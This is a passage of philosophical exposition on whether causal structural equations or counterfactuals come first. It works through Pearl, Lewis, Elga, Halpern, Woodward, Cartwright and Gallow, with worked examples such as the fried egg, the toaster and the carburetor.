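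Hitchcock's equations encode only counterfactuals that do not backtrack, and one of his examples shows how much depends on this. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Let T be the trainee's shot, B the presence of his bullet in flight, S the supervisor's shot and V the victim's death:

- T = 1
- S = not T
- B = T
- V = B or S

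To suppose that the bullet had not been in flight, we replace B = T with B = 0. The trainee has still shot, so the supervisor doesn't, and the victim lives. If we backtracked instead, we would infer that the trainee can't have fired, so the supervisor must have, and the victim dies. Only the first result fits the equations.

For Hitchcock, whether this reading is reductive depends on what makes counterfactuals true. If their truth depends only on non-causal facts, as Lewis believed, "then the correctness of a set of structural equations does as well." Hitchcock does not argue for Lewis's view, and others who read equations as counterfactuals don't accept it. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), ties the relevant counterfactuals to interventions, which he defines in causal terms, so he does not intend his version as a reduction. The counterfactual reading by itself is therefore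 neutral about reduction, because it explains equations in terms of non-backtracking counterfactuals without saying what makes those counterfactuals true.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl starts from the model. He writes Yₓ(u) for the value that Y would have had in context u if X had been x. To define it, he intervenes on the model M to set X to x, which gives a modified model Mₓ. Then

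Yₓ(u) = the solution for Y in Mₓ, given the context u.

If we know the context, we only have to solve the equations. Usually we don't know it, but we have some evidence about what actually happened. In that case, Pearl uses three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

The two tutoring models from the previous section illustrate them. In both, x = u and z = 2x + e₂, where x is tutoring, u motivation and z homework. The exam mark is y = 3z + u + e₃ in M and y = 3z + x + e₃ in M′. Suppose that a pupil's tutoring is 1 above average, her homework 3 above and her mark 12 above. What would her mark have been with an average amount of tutoring?

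1. *Abduction* uses the evidence to work out the exogenous variables. From x = u we get u = 1. From 3 = 2 + e₂ we get e₂ = 1. In M, 12 = 9 + 1 + e₃, so e₃ = 2.
2. *Action* replaces the equation x = u with x = 0.
3. *Prediction* solves the modified model with the exogenous values from the first step. Homework is now 1, and in M the mark is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.

In M′ the first step gives the same three exogenous values, but the mark is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 because the direct benefit of tutoring is gone. So the same facts about the pupil support different counterfactuals, depending on which equation is correct.

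When the evidence leaves the context uncertain, abduction yields probabilities. To extend Pearl's example of the Kennedy assassination, suppose there was a 1% chance of a second gunman who would have shot if Oswald didn't. We learn that Oswald shot and Kennedy died. The probability of a second gunman stays at 1%, because he would have held his fire once Oswald shot. We then set Oswald's shot to 0 and solve, and Kennedy dies with probability 1%. That is why we reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To evaluate "If Oswald *didn't* kill Kennedy, someone else did", we keep Kennedy's death as a known fact and give up our belief that Oswald shot him. The probability of a second gunman then rises to 100%.

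Lewis's theory starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Pearl says that his counterfactuals rest on mechanisms instead, and that one may read similarity into his procedure "as an afterthought".

Pearl illustrates the advantage with Kit Fine's old objection to Lewis. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which somebody had disconnected the switch, so that nothing happened, would resemble ours much more than a world in ruins would. Pearl replies that the smallest change needed to get the button pressed doesn't include disconnecting the switch. This is a fair reply, but a defender of Lewis can also answer Fine. Lewis gave little or no weight to mere resemblance between worlds and a great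 deal to exact match, and a world with a failed button-press would not match ours exactly, because it would still contain Nixon's memory of pressing the button.

### Why causation might have to come first

Pearl's procedure works, but that doesn't show that equations are more basic than counterfactuals. The case for that order needs an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To evaluate a counterfactual, we have to keep some actual facts and let others change with the supposition.
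2. The facts to keep are those that do not causally depend on what we are supposing.
3. No rule that leaves causation out picks out the same facts.
4. So counterfactuals rest on causal facts, and causal facts can't consist in counterfactuals.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1. Lewis himself notes that when we reason from a supposition, we can't use everything we know, because some of it would not have been true if the supposition had held.

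An example that philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser supports premise 2. Someone offers you a bet on a genuinely random coin toss, and you decline. The coin then lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. We hold the result fixed even though the toss came after you declined, apparently because betting has no effect on coins. If your bet had caused somebody to toss the coin differently, we would be less sure. Hitchcock also uses causal terms to describe what a counterfactual theory must hold fixed. If *a* caused *c*, we must keep *a* when we suppose that *c* did not happen, and if *c* caused *e*, we must not keep *e*. But he offers these as conditions that the right counterfactuals must meet, and a non-causal rule might meet them.

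The argument therefore depends on premise 3. An obvious candidate for a non-causal rule is to keep the past fixed and let the laws of nature determine the rest. In Lewis's version, we consider worlds that are exactly like ours until shortly before the time of the supposition, then change no more than they must to make it true, and obey our laws afterwards. Without the short transition, the rule would absurdly imply that if a match a foot away from the box had been struck at noon, it would have jumped that foot instantly.

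This rule works for most everyday cases, including the barometer. A small fault in the instrument is enough to produce a higher reading, and the air pressure and the storm stay as they were. The rule works less well for the random coin, because the coin lands tails in some of the worlds it selects. Lewis, who assumes for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic, gives two other reasons against the rule. It doesn't apply to suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". It also excludes by definition nearly every case in which the past depends on the future, although time travel stories seem to make sense and physicists have taken some such cases seriously. Lewis wants the normal direction of dependence to follow from how our world happens to be.

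### Small miracles and a fried egg

Lewis's solution is to rank the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is to avoid big, widespread violations of our laws, and the next is to maximize the region that matches our world exactly. Neither criterion refers to causes or the direction of time.

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, explains how this is supposed to work and then argues that it fails. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and we ask what would have happened if she hadn't. If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that both obey them and differ at one moment differ at every moment. So a world that obeys our laws but in which Gretta doesn't crack the egg never matches ours exactly, past or future. A world that breaks our laws very slightly is a better candidate, because it can match ours exactly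 until just before 8:00. A tiny "miracle" then occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in Gretta's brain, and she puts the egg back in the fridge.

We could instead imagine a world with a different past and a miracle *after* 8:00 that makes its future match ours exactly. Lewis thought this would take an enormous miracle. By 8:05 in our world, there are bits of egg on the pan, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and perhaps a neighbour has filmed her. If she never cracked it, the miracle would have to produce all these traces at once.

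| World in which Gretta doesn't crack the egg | Exact match with our world | Miracle needed, according to Lewis | Miracle needed, according to Elga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws hold throughout | Never | None | None |
| Miracle just before 8:00 | Everything earlier | Small | Small |
| Miracle at 8:05 | Everything later | Huge | Small |

Elga disagrees about the last row. If we run the laws backwards from the actual state of the world at 8:05, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This requires the molecules to be coordinated with extraordinary precision. If we move a few molecules in the pan very slightly at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. The egg stays in the pan as we go further back, so in this history Gretta never cracked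 it.

After 8:05 everything is exactly as it actually was. Lewis mistakenly assumed that a world without the cracking would have no traces of it before the miracle. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's film already exist at 8:05, but they record a cracking that never happened. So Lewis's two criteria give us no reason to prefer the world with our past to the world with our future. Elga adds that the same is true of milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and many other everyday processes that increase entropy.

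*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) defends Lewis by arguing that similarity should also take account of the laws of the special sciences, among which it counts the second law of thermodynamics. In Elga's world, a cold egg warms up and misleading evidence forms spontaneously, so that world's past violates the second law on a large scale, even though it obeys the laws of mechanics.

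This reply keeps causes out of the ranking, so it does not break Hall and Paul's rule against smuggling them in. Philosophers test every analysis against cases, and using causal judgments to choose a rule is different from mentioning causes in the rule, so it is a weak objection that the reply's defenders adjust the criteria until they get the causal verdicts they want. A better objection is that they still have to explain why these similarities matter so much, when we could have ranked worlds in many other ways.

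Elga's egg example shows that one non-causal rule fails. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that every such rule fails, which remains unproved. Even if it is true, it only rules out reducing causation to counterfactuals. Causal facts might still reduce to something else, which would then underlie the counterfactuals as well.

### Hall's charge, and what translation can show

Ned Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) makes the opposite charge to Pearl's, that causal models merely represent a counterfactual structure we must already understand. To write BS = SH or BH, we must first have a view about what would happen to the bottle if neither rock hit it. If so, a structural-equations account of causation is just a counterfactual account in better notation.

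The three structural equations for Suzy, Billy and the bottle are an efficient notation for ten counterfactuals, two for SH and four each for BH and BS. We can leave each of these variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, in any of four contexts, and the ten counterfactuals are enough to work out all 108 resulting cases. Hitchcock likewise describes the equations as a fundamental set of counterfactuals from which we can derive the rest, and he uses this to answer a charge of circularity. When we test whether the trainee's shot mattered, we can work out from the pattern of counterfactual dependence alone that we should hold the supervisor's inaction fixed, without a prior belief about what caused her not to shoot. He is right about the test, but it takes the basic counterfactuals as input, and premise 3 concerns what makes them true.

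Pearl could reply to Hall that we know what would happen to the bottle because we know how rocks and glass behave. Hall could answer that knowing how glass behaves *is* knowing what it would do if something hit it. Each can redescribe the other's starting point, which raises the question of whether the two frameworks are the same.

Acyclic (or "recursive") causal models restrict counterfactuals more than Lewis's possible-worlds framework does, as Halpern shows in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011). A principle called *reversibility* holds in all acyclic causal models but not in all possible-worlds models. David Galles and Pearl proved this themselves, so the conclusion they drew from comparing the two logics in 1998, that acyclic causal models add no restrictions to those in Lewis's framework, was not quite right.

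Halpern's counterexample uses three abstract variables, but we can turn it into a story. Ann, Bob and Carol all stayed at home last night. Bob and Carol only go out together. Of the worlds in which Ann went to the party, the one most like ours is the one in which she went alone, and the next is the one in which all three went. Three counterfactuals are then true:

- If Ann and Bob had gone, Carol would have gone.
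- If Ann and Carol had gone, Bob would have gone.
- If Ann had gone, Bob would have stayed at home.

No acyclic causal model of these three variables allows this combination. If Bob's equation comes before Carol's, then making Carol go can't affect Bob. So if he goes when Ann and Carol do, he would have gone with Ann anyway, and the last counterfactual is false. The reverse order fails for a similar reason. We could add a variable for the couple's joint decision, but then an intervention that sent Bob to the party would leave Carol at home. To keep the counterfactual about Carol, we would have to reason back from Bob's going to the couple's decision and forward again to Carol, which is backtracking.

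Halpern then rescues a corrected version of the claim, which Pearl told him was what he had meant. Call a possible-worlds model recursive if we can order its variables so that changing a later one never changes an earlier one in the closest world. Recursive possible-worlds models and acyclic causal models validate exactly the same principles, at least in a simple language. (It has no "or" in the *if*-clause, so it can't express "if he had picked a different running mate or spent his money more wisely, he would have won.")

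The match breaks down beyond acyclic models. Halpern's example can be put in terms of three lamps in a ring, all off, where each lamp comes on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. These equations contain a loop, but they have a single solution under every intervention. Switching on lamp 1 turns on lamp 2 and leaves lamp 3 off, switching on lamp 2 turns on lamp 3 and leaves lamp 1 off, and switching on lamp 3 turns on lamp 1 and leaves lamp 2 off.

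No ranking of worlds by closeness can reproduce this. If lamp 1 is on in a closest world where at least one lamp is on, then that world is also a closest world where lamp 1 is on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But then it is also a closest world where lamp 2 is on, so lamp 3 must be on. The same contradiction follows if we start from lamp 2 or lamp 3. Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside an axiom about "or" as irrelevant to their language, although a proof about the lamps needs it in an intermediate step. Halpern doubts that such models describe any interesting real situation, so a reductionist need not worry much about them.

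In the acyclic case, the translation between structural equations and counterfactuals succeeds, but this doesn't establish which explains the other. The match between entropy and the direction of time leaves the same question open.

To turn a causal model into a possible-worlds model, Halpern *stipulates* that the closest world in which X = x is the one that the modified equations describe. This shows that some ranking of worlds fits the equations, but the reduction needs Lewis's ranking, with its small miracles and exact match, to be the one that fits, and the proof doesn't show this. In the other direction, Halpern derives the equation for each variable from the closest worlds, and the proof doesn't require a mechanism behind the equation. So neither Lewis nor Pearl can use the theorem to show that his own starting point explains the other's.

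In *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, Markus (2021) compares Pearl with Lewis and with the statistician Donald Rubin, and reaches a similar verdict. He accepts that one can express Pearl's theory in the notation of its rivals, but calls this a weak form of equivalence. He argues that the theories differ in too many fundamental ways to be equivalent in any stronger sense.

### Pearl and Imbens on where to start

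Rubin's approach, the main alternative to structural equations in statistics and economics, starts from *potential outcomes*. For a patient who might take a drug, Y(1) is the outcome with the drug and Y(0) the outcome without it. Researchers state their assumptions directly about these quantities. Both orders of explanation therefore have defenders among practising data analysts. Pearl and the economist Guido Imbens argued about the two orders in 2014, in the comments on Pearl's blog post on the "first law of causal inference".

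The law is Pearl's definition of Yₓ(u). In his post, Pearl compares a structural equation to a function in calculus and counterfactuals to its derivatives, which one could teach as free-standing symbols but which come from the function. Imbens replied that he starts with the potential outcomes. He found it hard to write down the equations connecting the observed variables, and thought his own way was easier and less likely to lead to mistakes.

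When Pearl pressed him for a reason, Imbens offered an example from the economist Toru Kitagawa. A firm's output Q depends on its labour L and on unobserved features of the firm, such as management quality. The firm knows its production function and chooses L to maximize profit. Suppose, for instance, that Q(L) = 20√L, each unit of output sells for 1, and an hour of labour costs 2.

| Hours of labour | Output | Wages | Profit |
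|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 120 | 72 | 48 |

The firm hires 25 hours of labour because of what it would have produced with 16 or 36. Imbens concluded that the actual amount of labour depends on all the potential outcomes, including those that never occur. So we also can't treat labour as randomly assigned, since firms with better production functions will hire more.

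Pearl answered that Kitagawa's production function is already a structural equation. Writing "(x)" after the y in any equation y = f(x, u) gives the potential outcome Y(x). Maximizing over L leaves an equation for labour in terms of price and wage, which contains no potential outcome. With the numbers above, the equation is L = (10p/w)², where p is the price and w the wage, and it gives 25 when p = 1 and w = 2.

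Both descriptions of the firm are correct, and one can calculate with either. In Imbens's example, the manager acts on a belief about what the firm would produce, and Imbens himself speaks of agents acting on "perceptions of" potential outcomes. The manager actually has that belief, so the example doesn't show that unrealized outcomes themselves have effects. Pearl's arguments aren't metaphysical either. He says that his starting point is better for computation and easier for people to think with, particularly when they have to judge whether a treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. An economist might prefer to start from production functions and an epidemiologist from a diagram, but neither preference is evidence about what makes the resulting counterfactuals true.

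### Counterfactuals without interventions

Counterfactuals might also come from a probability distribution over pairs of worlds, one factual and one counterfactual, rather than from similarity or causal equations. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, take such a distribution as basic and do not derive it from equations. It gives the probability of every combination of events in the two worlds. They also argue that a theory of counterfactuals does not need interventions.

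Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed once in the actual world and once in the counterfactual world. If all four combinations of heads and tails have a probability of 0.25, we can infer nothing about the counterfactual result from the actual one. If heads–heads and tails–tails each have a probability of 0.5, the counterfactual result always matches the actual one. Someone who says "you would have won" about Morgenbesser's coin has the second distribution in mind. Pearl's procedure always treats exogenous variables this way, carrying their values over from the actual situation, whereas Park and colleagues allow anything in between.

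A larger example concerns a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. The table of probabilities gives a 20% chance that the student would have passed if we had *observed* them attending. This is the probability that the student skips and fails in the factual world but attends and passes in the counterfactual world (0.01), divided by the probability that the student skips and fails in the factual world but attends in the counterfactual world (0.05).

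This calculation involves no causal assumption, as a reductionist would want. But Park and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether attending the class helps anyone to pass, since a student who chooses to attend in the counterfactual world may also differ in other ways. The distribution over pairs of worlds also needs an explanation, because nobody observes both members of a pair.

The framework needs a second ingredient, causal kernels, to describe what would have happened if somebody had *forced* the student to attend. A causal kernel specifies the probabilities that result from an intervention. In the example, forcing attendance raises the student's chance of passing to about 24%. The original distribution imposes a few constraints on the kernels but doesn't determine them, so the modeller has to supply them. Structural equations encode counterfactuals about interventions like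 this one, for which the framework takes causal information as primitive.

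## Interventions, and whether each equation can be changed alone

Pearl defines an intervention as an operation on a model's equations, whereas James Woodward defines it as a causal process in the world. Woodward's process sets the value of one variable in such a way that, if a second variable also changes, the change must have come through the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls Pearl's kind of intervention a *setting* intervention and notes that it needs no actual or possible cause to carry it out. We can write SH = 0 whether or not anything could have deflected Suzy's rock. Pearl's notion suits someone who already has the equations and wants to calculate with them, but it is less useful for explaining what makes an equation causal. Pearl stipulates that intervening on X leaves every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from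 X to Y. An explanation of what it is for X to cause Y can't start by assuming that mechanism. Woodward therefore defines an intervention on X *with respect to Y* without presupposing that X affects Y.

### Woodward's four conditions

In a drug trial, let X be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I a coin toss that decides who gets the drug. The toss is an intervention on X with respect to Y only if it meets four conditions, which *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020) sets out and examines.

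| Condition | How the trial could violate it | Causal term |
|---|---|---|
| I causes X | Patients ignore the result of the toss | "causes" |
| I acts as a switch: at certain values of I, X depends on I alone and not on its other causes | Some patients buy the drug elsewhere | "causes", "depends" |
| Every directed path from I to Y goes through X | Getting a pill makes patients hopeful, and hope speeds recovery | "directed path", meaning a chain of causes |
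| I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y by a path that avoids X | The tosses happen to favour younger patients, who recover faster anyway | "causes" |

Even the condition about statistical independence applies only to variables that *cause* recovery. Woodward then defines the intervention itself as I taking a value that is an *actual cause* of X's value, which adds another causal term. He later relaxed the requirement that I act as a switch, because Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines had shown that a "soft" intervention can be enough. For example, a doctor who encourages some patients to take the drug changes the probability that they take it without removing their other reasons. This can still reveal whether the drug works.

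Woodward uses interventions to define causes. X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. Holding them fixed matters when influences cancel. If a drug helps the heart directly but does equal harm by raising blood pressure, it has no overall effect on the heart, and we can see its direct benefit only by holding blood pressure fixed. The direct causes of Y are the variables that belong on the right-hand side of its structural equation, so Woodward's definition is also an account of what the equation means.

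In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried something similar to defining interventions without causal terms. They proposed that A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective means by which a free agent could bring about B. They hoped to avoid circularity because we all know from experience what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another before we have any general idea of causation.

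An act can be free and still not be a suitable intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then sets a barometer's dial by hand to match it. The dial is still correlated with storms, though it doesn't cause them. We therefore have to require that the act be independent of the other causes of storms. In the drug trial, we also have to require that the act not affect recovery by another route, such as hope. These are two of Woodward's conditions, and both are causal.

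### Does the circle matter?

Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions, and interventions in terms of causation. He accepts that this isn't a reduction, but denies that it is viciously circular. Suppose a coin toss determines who takes a drug. To find out whether the drug causes recovery, we need to know that the toss determines who takes it, that the toss doesn't affect recovery by another route, and that it is independent of the other causes of recovery. We don't need to know already whether the drug works, and if we did, no experiment could teach us anything new about causes.

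The account also has consequences that conflict with other theories, so its definition of causation is not empty. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause on Woodward's account, because an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have kept it alive. The failure is not a cause on theories that require a cause to transfer energy or momentum to its effect.

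This is a good defence of the account as a guide to testing. Henk de Regt accepts it on those terms, but thinks that a theory of what causal claims *mean* remains viciously circular. Strandin explains that this is because Woodward is defining the general relation "… causes …", rather than a particular claim such as "this drug causes recovery", and the general relation appears in its own definition.

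Some acceptable definitions mention the thing they define. We can define a person's descendants as their children together with the children of their descendants. This works because "their children" gives us a starting point, which Woodward's definition lacks. For the drug to cause recovery, the toss must cause people to take the drug. That requires a possible intervention on the toss, which must in turn cause the toss to come out a certain way, and so on. Woodward could stop the regress by accepting some basic cases of causation that don't depend on interventions. But he wants interventions to give the content of all causal claims, and he says that a second, independent condition for causation would raise "puzzling questions" about how the two are related.

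Strandin then proves that the definition is too weak to determine which variables cause which. Suppose that nothing causes anything in a set of variables with arbitrary correlations. There are then no interventions, because an intervention has to cause something. So no variable meets Woodward's condition for being a cause, which agrees with the supposition. The definition is therefore compatible with there being no causation, whatever the correlations.

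The drug trial shows the same weakness. Suppose patients recover more often when the coin toss assigns them the drug. One explanation is that the toss leads them to take the drug and the drug cures them. Another is that the drug does nothing and the toss itself cures them. On the second explanation, the toss violates the condition about directed paths, so it isn't an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery, and Woodward's definition gives us no reason to call the drug a cause. Both explanations are consistent with the definition and the correlations. We reject the second because we know that coin tosses don't cure people, but this is causal knowledge that we need to apply the definition and can't get from it.

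When most causal relations are already given, the definition may settle the last one, but a world with no causal relations also satisfies it. Strandin traces the problem to Woodward's refusal to assume Hans Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, either because one thing causes the other or because they have a common cause. Adding this principle would exclude the world of correlations without causes. It wouldn't decide between the two stories about the drug, since both explain the correlation.

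Woodward's defence therefore succeeds in explaining one causal claim at a time, or one arrow in a diagram, by relying on others that we already accept. It doesn't explain what makes the whole collection of claims true, or why there are any arrows.

### Why each equation should be separately changeable

Woodward's definition also requires that an intervention on every cause be *possible*, but it is unclear in what sense. The position of the moon affects the tides, but any physical process strong enough to move the moon might also disturb the oceans directly. If so, no physically possible process meets his conditions for an intervention. Similarly, if an event is truly random, as the decay of an atom seems to be, nothing can cause it to happen at a given moment, though it can still have effects.

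Woodward concludes that an intervention need only be logically or conceptually possible, as long as we have some basis for saying what it would do. For example, Newton's theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon were elsewhere, without describing how it got there.

The demand for possible interventions is closely related to autonomy. Philosophers call a system *modular* if it is possible to disrupt each of its equations while the others go on holding. Woodward defends modularity as part of what we mean by a mechanism, and his argument goes roughly like this:

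1. Each equation in a correct model represents a distinct mechanism.
2. If two mechanisms are distinct, it is possible to interfere with one and leave the other alone.
3. So it is possible to disrupt each equation in a correct model by itself.

On this view, if we can't disrupt two equations separately, we have wrongly described a single mechanism as two. Daniel Hausman adds an empirical reason to expect modularity. We usually mention only one or two causes of an event, but its complete cause includes many helping conditions and the absence of many disturbances. Two effects are unlikely to have *all* of these in common, so there should nearly always be something we could use to change one effect without the other.

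### A toaster and a carburetor

Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that it is wishful thinking to expect the world to be arranged so conveniently that each equation can be changed alone. In an ordinary toaster, heat expands a metal sensor, which completes a circuit and releases a lever. The lever's movement pushes the toast rack open, but it also breaks the circuit. Cartwright can't find another cause that would affect the rack alone. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it must move exactly as the lever does for as long as the toaster is intact.

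Hausman could say that the bolting is itself a helping cause of the rack's movement, and that we could change it without changing the circuit. Cartwright replies that the bolting is part of what makes this a toaster of a certain design, and that there is no general law about levers and racks in which it could be a helping cause. Even if we count the bolting as a cause, it may not give us a way to change the rack's movement independently. Every properly built toaster has its bolts in place, so there is no variation to study. If we include faulty toasters, we can't assume that loose bolts occur independently of other faults. And loosening a bolt might free the rack without letting us move it to any position we like.

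Cartwright's other device, the carburetor, shows more clearly how several equations can depend on the same thing. In *Causation*, she writes four equations for the part that controls how much fuel enters the chamber. They connect the suction from the pistons, the air pressure, the airflow and the fuel drawn out of a tube, and all four equations depend on the shape of the chamber. Engineers design it this way because a separate part for each equation would waste space and materials.

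A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let S be the suction from the pistons, D the drop in air pressure at the narrowest part of the carburetor, and G the fuel that this drop draws out. Let w be the width of the narrow part, and suppose that

- D = S/w²
- G = w × D

The width is part of the design, not a variable in this model, and it determines both equations. An engineer who wants more fuel notices that G rises with w and doubles the width from 1 to 2, with the suction at 8.

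| | D | G |
|---|---|---|
| Original carburetor | 8 | 8 |
| What the engineer expects if only the equation for G changes | 8 | 16 |
| What happens when both equations change | 2 | 4 |

The engineer expects twice as much fuel but gets half as much. Cartwright makes the same point without numbers: widening the passage lets more fuel through but also weakens the pressure drop that sucks the fuel out, so the change will probably be counterproductive.

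I don't think—

a defender of modularity might say—that widening the passage is the right test. It is a clumsy tool that alters two mechanisms at once. An external pump could hold the pressure drop at 5 and leave the width alone. The equation for G would still hold and give 5 units of fuel, as Pearl's operation on D predicts. So equations that share a physical basis may still allow separate interventions on their variables.

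Cartwright blocks this reply with further examples. One is a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, inside a cover that nobody can penetrate without affecting every part at once. Another is a bomb that nobody can defuse. If causation requires separate interventions, either such devices are impossible or the steps inside them aren't causal, however much they resemble causal steps elsewhere, and neither option is attractive. Cartwright also finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C comes about rather than on how C and E are related.

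The sealed device is a convincing counterexample if interventions have to be physically possible, but not if they only have to be conceivable, since we can conceive of a small miracle that stops one part inside the cover. We would then need a reason to think that the later parts would stop too, and the obvious reason is that we know the causal laws by which they work. In that case, the laws support the claim about the intervention, so the intervention can't be what gives the laws their causal content.

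Hausman and Woodward had also used the link between causation and manipulation to argue for the *causal Markov condition*, which says, roughly, that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) grant that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and restate it, though some of her criticisms don't persuade them. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) replies that their proof is invalid. She adds that they present its premise as the claim that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, when it says only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test. This difference also matters for modularity, because a sealed device threatens only the claim that every cause must be able to pass the test, not the claim that passing it is enough for causation.

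### What a failure of modularity would cost

Sealed devices pose a bigger problem for Pearl than for Cartwright. Pearl distinguishes structural equations from ordinary algebra by saying that every subset of them describes the system under some intervention. In a sealed device, some subsets describe situations that are physically impossible, so his criterion doesn't fully specify what the equations mean.

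Pearl replies to Cartwright that "symbolic modularity does not assume physical modularity". We can always change one equation on paper, keep the rest, and define causal quantities by the result. This is true, but it gives up part of his original explanation. His multiplier and adder had separate equations because somebody could take control of the connection between them while the adder kept adding. If we appeal only to changes on paper, we must already know which equation belongs to which variable, and we no longer have a physical fact about separate control to tell us.

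Pearl also argues that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without modularity, since we wouldn't know what to hold fixed. Cartwright answers that any rule that always gives a definite answer removes the ambiguity. Suppose that v is the only cause of both x₁ and x₂, and that nothing else can change x₁. We could adopt the rule that we suppose a different x₁ by changing v. Then x₂ changes too, and "if x₁ had been different, x₂ would have been different" is true. This claim is sensible for some purposes, though we can't use it to conclude that x₁ causes x₂. Pearl's rule is better for inferring causes from counterfactuals, but it may not apply to this system. Cartwright concludes that a method that works for one kind of system need not work for another, and that a system can have causal laws even if the method fails for it.

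For her, then, the failure of modularity only limits which systems we can treat in Pearl's way. She thinks "cause" covers many different relations, such as pushing, sucking and attracting, which share no interesting feature. When a system is modular, it makes sense to ask what an intervention on one variable would do, and the answer is often useful. Her view of the toaster seems the better one. We have good reason to say that the lever moves the rack, and we don't withdraw that claim when we learn how firmly the bolts hold. But if causal laws can exist without modularity, then autonomy isn't what makes an equation causal, and Pearl needs another account of what does.

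### The machine underneath the equations

Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, raises a related problem in reply to Menzies, who proposed in 2012 that the causal structure of a mechanism is a series of modular equations leading from its input to its output. Cartwright tests this proposal on a pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. Flying a kite opens a door, which lets moths out of a cage to eat a flannel shirt. As the shirt gets lighter, a shoe on the other end of its string drops onto a switch, and after several more steps a woodpecker pecks the pencil sharp.

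We can write an equation for each step, starting with "door opens = kite flies". Substituting each equation into the next gives "pencil sharp = kite flies", so in Menzies's sense we have explained how kites sharpen pencils. We can also use the equations to predict, correctly, that the pencil will stay blunt if somebody holds the door shut, and to work out that if there is no wind, we can skip the kite and lift the cage off the woodpecker by hand.

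Now suppose that nobody has interfered with the machine, but a pulley has split, so the kite flies and the door stays shut. The equations have no variable for the pulley, so we can't use them to find the fault, and they would be the same for many other machines with different parts. Cartwright therefore distinguishes the equations from the underlying arrangement that makes them true, which she calls a *nomological machine*. She admits that we could include this arrangement in the equations by adding a variable for whether the machine is intact. But that variable would behave differently from the rest. There may be a probability that the kite flies on a given day, but there is generally no probability that somebody builds a machine of this design.

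If Cartwright is right, the equations for a toaster or a pencil sharpener aren't primitive in the world, because they hold in virtue of something else. She explains them by the *capacities* of the parts, meaning the stable contributions the parts make to what happens, as a mass contributes a certain pull on other masses. Capacities are themselves causal, so this is not yet a reduction of causation. She also concedes that we can derive the equations from capacities only in special cases, such as forces, where we have a rule for adding the contributions.

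### Gallow's regions of possible worlds

Gallow thinks that correct causal models are modular, but that reading their equations as lists of counterfactuals can't explain why. In one example, a rifleman will fire at a deserter if and only if the captain gives the order, and the deserter will die if and only if the rifleman fires. In fact the captain stays silent. On the counterfactual reading, the two equations are correct if certain counterfactuals are true in the actual world. But if an intervention makes the captain give the order, the result is a different possible world, and the equation for the deserter's death must still be correct in that world. The truth of the counterfactuals in the actual world doesn't guarantee this.

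Adding a sergeant shows how it could fail. Suppose that in the closest world where the captain gives the order, a sergeant stands by, ready to shoot if the rifleman doesn't. In the closest world where the captain gives the order *and* the rifleman holds his fire, there is no sergeant, and the deserter lives. All the counterfactuals on the list are true in the actual world. Yet if the captain gave the order, the deserter's death would no longer depend on the rifleman.

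Gallow argues that no finite list of counterfactuals is enough, because there is no limit to how many interventions can follow one another. We could add a second list stating that the first would remain true after any intervention, but the second list would also have to remain true after interventions, which would require a third, and so on.

He proposes instead that an equation for a variable V is correct if it holds throughout a suitable region of possible worlds, which he calls V's *causal field*. The region must contain the actual world. It must also be closed, meaning that for any world in the region and any supposed values of variables other than V, the closest worlds where those variables have those values are also in the region. The equation therefore still holds however many such suppositions we make in a row. A final condition excludes models that leave something out. For example,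 if Billy throws only when Suzy doesn't, a model that treats their throws as unrelated is incorrect, because a rival with the same variables includes everything in that model plus the missing connection.

This lets Gallow define an intervention on V as a supposition that takes us out of V's region but keeps us inside the regions of all the other endogenous variables. If we bribe the captain to give the order, the rifleman fires, but he still does what the captain orders, so we haven't left the region for his firing and haven't intervened on it. Suppose instead that the captain doesn't want to kill the deserter but is happy for the rifleman to let off steam. If we put up a bullet-proof screen, the captain gives the order and the rifleman fires. This is an intervention on the deserter's death, because the screen breaks only the connection between the shot and the death.

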